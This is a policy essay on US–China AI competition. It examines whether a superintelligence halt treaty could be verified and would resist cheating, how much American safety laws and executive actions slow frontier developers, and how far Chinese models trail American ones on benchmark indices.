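Each country can trust a treaty only if it can check that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but showing them too much may expose its military secrets. Inspection is easier when the forbidden activity looks different from ordinary civilian work and when the army and the economy do not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all AI to work.

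They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. With current methods, building it would require the largest data centers, which are visible by satellite. A country could keep its military AI in other buildings, so inspectors would learn nothing about it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips would provide further checks, though every method misses something.

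| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone building a very large data center? | Satellite images, power use, chip purchases | Work divided among many smaller sites |
| What are existing data centers doing? | Auditors on site, devices in the chips | A forbidden training run that looks like permitted work |
| Has anyone found a much better algorithm? | Whistleblowers, contact with researchers | Research by a small team with few chips |
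| Has anyone copied an advanced model? | Security records, informants | A file on a hidden computer |

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could split training across distant sites or needed far fewer chips. Leahy and Alfour's GPT-2 figures show how large such savings can be, at least for a small old model. A treaty that limited computing power would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved and would eventually cover computers that ordinary businesses use.

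Inspectors may also find it harder to tell forbidden work from permitted work than Katzke and Futerman supposed in December 2024. The leading American companies now sell access to their best models and use AI to write most of their own code. An inspector would need to know whether a model was helping a customer write an ordinary program or helping the company design its next model, perhaps on the same chips. A rule against training any model above a certain size would be easier to check than a rule against superintelligence, but it would also block many useful models that don't pose the dangers of superintelligence.

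China would be harder to monitor than the United States. American employees can talk to reporters or Congress, while a Chinese employee who exposed a secret state project would run a much greater personal risk. The United States would probably want more inspectors in China to make up for this, and Beijing might regard them as spies.

### Whether cheating would pay

The most serious objection to a halt is that one country might stop while the other secretly continues and gets superintelligence with nobody close behind. The more faithfully the first country keeps its promise, the more time the cheater has to finish. Even a small chance of undetected cheating matters, because the country that stopped could lose everything.

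Katzke and Futerman reply that cheating would not be worth it, because a country that built superintelligence alone would still risk war, loss of control and tyranny at home. They therefore believe superintelligence is what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and cheats only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

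They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. If both countries stop, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This assumes the table lists the payoffs in the order that fits their description. A country that believes the other will comply with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from complying and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from cheating. Complying is better whenever *p* is greater than one ninth. A country should therefore keep the agreement even if it thinks the other is probably cheating, so inspections could be far from perfect.

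But this result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. A government confident that it could control superintelligence would value winning much more. The next table changes only that number.

| Points for being the only one to race | How likely the other side's compliance must be for complying to pay |
|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's number) | More than 11 percent |
| 5 | More than 17 percent |
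| 9 | More than 50 percent |
| 10 or more | Complying never pays |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman's own example, with its 10 and 20 percent risks, is close to one. In their example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. The example leaves out the risks of war and a coup, which would make building less attractive. Even so, whether an imperfect treaty could hold depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks its own superintelligence would be.

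Supporters of a treaty can also point out that inspectors only need to discover a secret project before it succeeds. The cheater would have to work with fewer chips than it could use openly, which ought to slow it down. Once the project was discovered, other countries could impose sanctions or restart their own work. This argument is convincing if the project would take years, but if AI could improve itself from roughly human level to superintelligence in months, inspectors might find the project too late.

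Without a treaty, China could use all of its chips openly, so even a treaty that it partly evaded might slow it down. But the United States would also have slowed down, and would have less AI capability to fall back on if the treaty failed. Leahy and Alfour's penalties are meant to reduce that risk by deterring cheating, but they work only if other countries detect violations and are willing to punish them.

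Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. They quote Allan Krass, who wrote in 1985 that verifying nuclear treaties only helps countries that already recognize "the futility and danger of the arms race". Trump dismisses the worst fears about AI, so he has little reason to offer a halt, and Beijing would have little reason to believe him if he did.

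## How much rules slow American developers

A mutual halt would slow American developers by design. The rules that apply to them now, and most of those Congress might pass, are much milder. The first premise of the China argument, that regulation would slow developers by a meaningful amount, still has to be shown for these rules.

A rule can delay the release of a model, the research on the next one, or both. If it only delays the release, the company can still use the model in its own research, so the American lead in capability need not shrink.

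The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a rule with the opposite effect. Under the plan in Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. This would slow companies' research but give them a reason to release models sooner, because the 90 days would start only at release.

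### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Most of its duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the text of the law, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must:

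- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and then follow the plan
- publish a report on each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part
- send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months
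- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

Developers must publish the report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, and no agency has to approve the model, so the law requires no delay. The documents that companies already publish with their models count if they contain the right information. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such safety plans voluntarily. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the large category.

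SB 53 could still delay a release indirectly. If a company promises in its plan not to release a model until certain safeguards work, the state attorney general can sue it for breaking that promise. But the company chose that delay, and it can change the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amendment copied much of California's law, including the size thresholds and the rule on when to publish reports. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them $3 million for each repeat violation.

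New York also requires a filing. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer also pays a share of the regulator's costs. A company that forgot to file could in principle have to stop work in New York, but one that files in advance loses no time. It is harder to predict how the new regulator will use its power to add reporting requirements.

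The two laws are a small test of Trump's complaint about fifty rulebooks. A company can write one safety plan and one report per model for both states, and it can meet both deadlines for reporting incidents by following the shorter one. Each state also allows its regulator to accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. The second law therefore adds much less work for a developer than the first did. That would change if other states wrote laws that conflicted with these two.

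### Testing before release

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The agencies decide which models it covers by using classified tests to measure their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The public could get the model later still.

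The order can delay a release by 30 days, which PBS's *Trump signs executive order* described as less than some in the industry had expected. Companies can run their own safety tests during the same weeks, so the real delay may be shorter. They can also keep using the model in their own research during the testing the order calls for.

The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but lawyers still advised their clients to take it seriously. Mondaq warned that taking part might become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

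On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

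The withdrawal kept the models from customers for 19 days. How much it slowed research depends on who inside Anthropic could still use them. If everyone could, research barely slowed. But American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, and if the order had that effect, part of the research staff would have lost access too. Even a complete stop would have delayed research by 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. The episode evidently did not ruin Anthropic, since Karpf described the company as winning the race that September. But it does show that a president who opposes AI regulation can hold up a release for longer than SB 53 would.

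The White House accord of September 29 is less demanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to accept outside evaluators and board oversight, monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check the monitoring. The accord sets no waiting period and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It would mainly take up auditors' and employees' time, and would delay a model only if an auditor found a serious problem and the company chose to fix it first.

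### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days is different because it applies to research. A company could sell a new model right away but could not use it to make future models more capable.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a wide range of outcomes. Lifland also assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and Congress is unlikely to act so soon. The law Amodei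 describes would therefore probably cause less delay, unless regulators lengthened the wait.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate delays to superintelligence, a later milestone. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait like Anthropic's delays it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because researchers spend all of takeoff working with slightly outdated AI, but not much longer because the older AI is nearly as good. Since both estimates come from one model, their agreement does little to confirm either. Lifland also wants longer waits than Amodei does, which gives him a reason to stress how little the shorter wait achieves.

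How much a law slows developers depends on what it forbids. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would require developers to register each version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety tests for a fixed period. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The proposal would let developers keep training the model during that time, on the grounds that a ban on further training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. Under a ban, better training methods would also pile up unused and could cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

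*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger rule, under which companies could use no more than 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable. The company in the paper's illustration uses 64 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year.

The table compares these delays with a lead of six months, which is the bottom of David Sacks's range and the top of Bessent's.

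| Rule or event | Delay to a release | Delay to research | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None required | Close to none | Close to zero |
| RAISE Act | None if the company files on time | Close to none | Close to zero |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | None required | Close to zero |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | 0 to 19 days | Up to 10 percent |
| White House accord | None required | Close to none | Close to zero |
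| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | None required | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work | About 33 percent, then 58 to 83 percent |
| Cap of 15 percent on capability research | None required | About a year | About 200 percent |

The first premise is therefore weak for the rules now in force and strong for a long wait or a tight cap. An opponent of regulation can reply that mild rules lead to strict ones, but that prediction about future legislation gives no reason to think that SB 53 itself slows research.

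### What testing costs

Counting days can miss the cost of paperwork and testing, because companies do much of it alongside other work. It still takes money and staff away from building models. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that cost as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. A company would pay higher salaries, so he assumes that the same work would cost it $25 million.
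2. He expects OpenAI's next big training run, for GPT-6, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would then add a thousandth at most.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of the cost of training.
4. For demands that safety advocates might make later, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, he adds "maybe another 1%".
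5. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2 percent more, American developers can afford a model 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8, times as big as China's best.

The tenfold advantage is the best supported of these figures. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put it at 9 to 1 in October 2026. The same rules would reduce that to about 8.8 to 1. The other inputs are guesses. Alexander estimated the nonprofits' budgets himself, chose the $25 million "for the sake of argument", and took the 1 percent from a few unnamed employees.

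Alexander's figure for the cost of the training run may be much too high. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released. Alexander's lowest figure for a single run, $25 billion, is fifty times that. If the run cost $2.5 billion, the same testing would be ten times as large a share of the cost.

Alexander considers that he might be off by a factor of ten, and that companies might face ten such burdens at once. He estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, so those costs can be converted into time. The conversion below assumes that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months.

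| Added cost of training | American advantage in model size | Lead lost, if tenfold compute is worth one to two years | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days | About 1 percent |
| 20 percent (ten times higher) | 8.3 times | 4 to 8 weeks | About 8 percent |
| 100 percent (ten burdens of 10 percent each) | 5 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months | About 30 percent |

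Alexander's conclusion would hold even if his estimate of the delay were ten times too low, though a loss of several weeks would no longer be trivial. Ten large burdens at once would matter a great deal, which supports the worry about rules accumulating. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act comes close to adding 10 percent to the cost of training.

A more basic weakness of the calculation is that it treats delay as an expense, as if a company could always make up for lost time by buying more chips. Hiring testers can be counted as an expense, but extra chips can't fully make up for a period when researchers aren't allowed to use their best model. The employees Alexander consulted named delay as one of the main burdens, but his percentage doesn't show it. His method suits rules that require disclosure and testing, but Lifland's is better for rules that require developers to wait.

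Alexander also thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules would shrink the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models, which could make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Mild rules might also prevent a disaster that would provoke much harsher ones, as the September 11 attacks did in aviation. The theft argument is only partly convincing, because SB 53 sets no minimum security standard and holds a company only to its own plan. Alexander believes selling advanced chips to China would narrow the gap far more than any safety rule under discussion.

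### Rules that fall on users

Alexander is more worried about Colorado's 2024 law on AI decisions. SB 53 imposes a roughly fixed cost on a few enormous companies, while Colorado's law imposes a recurring cost on every school, clinic or small business that uses AI to make decisions about people, and requires them to notify everyone a decision might affect.

He expects some of them to avoid AI altogether. He thinks that in some markets one company with good lawyers will become the safe choice, and customers will be afraid to try anything else. These losses are hard to measure, and a large advantage in compute does not make up for them. By June 2026 the AI company xAI had sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department had intervened in the case, according to Pillsbury (2026).

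Economists have measured effects of this kind for other laws. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2021) studied French companies, which have to follow many additional labor rules once they have 50 employees. If the rules discourage innovation, companies just below that size should innovate less, because success would mean growing to 50 employees and having to follow them.

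The study found that the share of companies that patented inventions fell sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size also responded less than others when demand for their exports rose. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5 percent. The rules reduced minor improvements but had little effect on radical inventions.

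If AI research slowed by the same 5 percent, American developers would fall behind by about 18 days for each year the rules were in force. That would be minor after one year but would add up to about three months after five years. But there are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies to frontier developers. The French rules make it more expensive to employ people, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI are also so far above the $500 million threshold that they can't avoid the law by staying slightly smaller. A company approaching the threshold might hesitate to cross it, but it would have to give up a lot of revenue to avoid publishing a safety plan.

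*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) found larger effects from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The study compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in American ones, before and after that date, to separate the law's effects from worldwide trends. Relative to the American companies, the number of European deals per week fell by 17.6 percent, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

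These numbers probably overstate the lasting damage. The study covers only the first months of the law, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. If others moved their money from Europe to the United States, the comparison counts the shift twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States. But even a temporary fall of that size is serious for a young company that needs investment to survive.

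The privacy law applies to almost any business that handles personal data, so it resembles Colorado's law much more than it resembles SB 53. The study therefore supports Alexander's contrast. Broad rules on everyday business can discourage investment in many small companies, and the cost of complying is hardest for companies without a legal department. The study is poor evidence about a rule that applies only to the largest developers.

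### China's own rules

China has regulated AI itself more heavily. Its 2023 rules on generative AI delayed some releases for months, yet Chinese models later came much closer to American ones. According to Sheehan, Chinese developers also have to screen their training data and their models' answers, and the tests contain thousands of questions. Later rules made companies label AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users. He considers all this far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order.

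Sheehan attributes China's catch-up to talent, capital and computing power, not to the rules. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build on a large scale. He attributes the more recent American gains to American companies' greater capital and computing power.

China's record can't show how much the rules slowed Chinese developers, because nobody knows how fast they would have advanced without the rules, and they might have caught up sooner. The rules also drove some companies out of generative AI, so the developers that remained may have been those best able to comply.

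Sheehan credits the Chinese government's approach to regulation with limiting the damage. It issued a series of narrow rules instead of one comprehensive law, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. Its officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but years of testing models taught them enough to make enforcement faster and more reasonable. American regulators have less of this experience. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has gained some by testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sheehan wants the government to expand that work.

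## How far behind China is

How much a two-month delay matters depends on the size of the American lead, which the officials quoted earlier put at three to nine months. Analysts who work from test results disagree even more widely. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. But in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

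### From scores to months

Researchers estimate the gap in months by using models' release dates to convert differences in test scores into time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model scores 160 on some scale and the best Chinese model scores 152. If American developers took six months to get from 152 to 160, the backward-looking gap is six months. If Chinese developers gain 12 points a year, they will reach 160 in eight months, which is the forward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did.

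Most published figures are backward-looking, because these need only past data. A forward-looking figure is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. It depends on how many chips and researchers the follower will have and how much AI will speed up the researchers' work. The leader will probably have advanced by then, so the follower would still be behind.

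Models come out every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can measure the lag from the release of the American model that scored just above it, which makes the lag look too short, or the one just below, which makes it look too long. Fitting a smooth trend line to each country's scores avoids that choice but can hide a sudden change of pace.

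### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly every question on a hard test and later ones get nearly everything right on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 45 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to its page on an earlier Moonshot model, *Kimi K2*.

The method comes from exam research. Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

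1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, because two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models took both.

The formula also shows why scores near the top of a test are hard to interpret. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

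| Model's capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 145 | 27 percent |
| 155 | 73 percent |
| 170 | 98.2 percent |
| 180 | 99.8 percent |

A ten-point difference in capability changes the score by 46 percentage points between the first two models, but by less than two between the last two. If two countries' best models both score in the high nineties, their scores are a poor measure of the capability gap between them.

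### Measurements in months

Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models for every day from 2023 to December 2025. It measured each day's gap as the time since the best American model had last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the gap was longest that spring.

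When Epoch's data ended, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the gap was about eight months. But a small score revision can change this estimate a lot. Epoch first scored the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 about two points below o3, and later, with more data, less than one point below. Epoch's rule counts models that close as equal, so the gap for December 2025 could fall to as little as four months.

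Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed models, the best of which are American. From January to May 2026, the open models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points in score. Epoch compares this eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A given number of points therefore does not always correspond to the same number of months.

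In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. In November, it found the same for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025.

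CAISI used a method like Epoch's, but without a separate slope for each test. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

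CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead of China, and that is a reason to check its work. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter gap in cybersecurity alone. On 70 tests of narrow skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

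### Gaps in percent

Other well-known estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months before narrowing to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg's figure fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

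A shrinking percentage gap between American and Chinese models' test scores is evidence that China is catching up on those tests, but a small gap can still mean a lag of several months. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 4 percent below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score when it was released five months earlier. The percentage gap will also shrink on tests where the leading models are close to the maximum score, because the leader has little room left to improve.

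### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how much the estimated gap depends on the tests used. Moonshot published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out in the previous seven weeks, so on those results alone, the gap would be a matter of weeks.

But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. As scaling01 points out, none tested cybersecurity, very long documents or serious mathematics. Outside testers found similar contrasts:

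- In a ranking of web design by users' preferences, Kimi K3 came first with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.
- On the hardest questions of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90.
- In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
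- On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

The two agencies did not convert these results into months. They called them preliminary, since they had run only a few tests.

To get a single figure, scaling01 first used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on that index, only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index, so scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability.

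From the first available results, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on Epoch's scale, between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. By that estimate, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the United States. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a gap of 6.1 months.

The score is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch's scores for American models, the bottom of that interval would mean a lag of about seven months, and the top a lag of a little under three months.

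### How long China would need to match Mythos

The best American model in July was stronger than the models just above Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April through a program called Glasswing. Epoch had not scored it, but scaling01 estimated its score at about 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. That score doesn't change Kimi K3's backward-looking gap, which depends only on when American models passed 155.5, so this measure misses any jump the leader has just made.

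For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the Chinese trends until they reached 161.

| Trend | Estimated date of reaching 161 | Months after Mythos Preview's release |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 |
| Z.AI | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 |
| Best Chinese model from any company | March 7, 2027 | 11 |

These months run from April 7, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The remaining wait was five to eight months when Kimi K3 was announced in July.

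The forecasts extend each company's past pace. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.AI 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1, so much of its apparent acceleration depends on one model with an estimated score. If the trends continued, China would match Mythos Preview but would not catch up with the United States. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027.

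### What public scores miss

Developers can choose tests that suit their models or train their models specifically for the tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as models two months old, whereas CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. On a widely used public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On a test that CAISI had written and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 and Claude scored 60. The wider gap on the private test is a good reason to trust unpublished tests more, although it does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public test, because the private one may demand different skills. Another blogger, thezvi, similarly thinks that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and notes in *On Kimi K3* that its estimated score on Epoch's index is exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

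The American lead is probably larger than a comparison of released models shows. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and scaling01 presumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had finished even better models by July. American companies also test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which might add another month between finishing a model and releasing it. Anthropic's recent decision to pause general releases of new frontier models will make released models an even poorer measure of the lead. Chinese companies must have unreleased models too, but nobody outside them knows how good these are.

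Capability scores also leave out how much computing power a model needs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 judges that it needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. A country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of such a model, which would matter if AI systems were doing research or fighting a war. But CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

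The estimate also depends on the day it is made, because a country's lag is smallest when one of its developers releases a strong model and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out. If no Chinese developer improved on it for six months, the lag would reach about eleven months before the next release reduced it. Epoch's daily average includes these waits, while an estimate made on the day of a release does not, which is one reason Epoch's seven months is longer than scaling01's figure for Kimi K3.

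### The likely size of the gap, and its direction

| Source | Models tested | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best from each country, 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch index, daily average | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch index, average | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
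| British institute, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Estimated score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The broad measures for 2026 show a gap of four to eight months, which is the best-supported range for models the public can use. It overlaps with Sacks's and Bessent's estimates. A gap of one to three months is plausible for everyday coding and agent work. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the overall gap was two to three months, but the results in mathematics and cybersecurity make that hard to accept. The Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu republished in Chinese gives a range of 3 to 12 months, which covers nearly every estimate. Counting unreleased models would probably increase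 the American lead, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

The gap has clearly shrunk over several years. Chow reports that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead in late 2022, and on Epoch's index the gap reached 14 months in May 2024. The British figures and Bloomberg's percentages suggest that it kept shrinking into 2026. After Kimi K3, some specialists believed it had almost closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In September the China specialist Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

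Since then, reports have suggested that China may fall further behind. The Business Times reported on November 26 that Z.AI had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. American companies' defenses against distillation and new limits on Chinese access to chips abroad caused the delay. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all access to foreign computing power. On November 27, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

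These are reports of delays and predictions, not new measurements. Z.AI also released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, that week, and says it matches models three or four times its size. But the delays make scaling01's prediction that Z.AI will match Mythos Preview in December look optimistic. The gap has probably stopped shrinking for now and may be growing again. If Chinese developers match Mythos Preview by March, they will have kept to their earlier trend despite the new restrictions.

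## What lets a follower catch up, and what a US slowdown would change

Chinese developers have usually stayed within a year of American ones with roughly a tenth of the computing power. This is partly due to their own research and partly due to spillover, the progress a follower makes only because the leader has advanced. The more China relies on spillover, the more an American slowdown would slow China too, even without a treaty.

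### Papers, people and proof that something works

A follower can use published research at almost no expense, but frontier companies now publish little about how they make their best models. Followers can still learn what is possible from the models these companies release, as DeepSeek did from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

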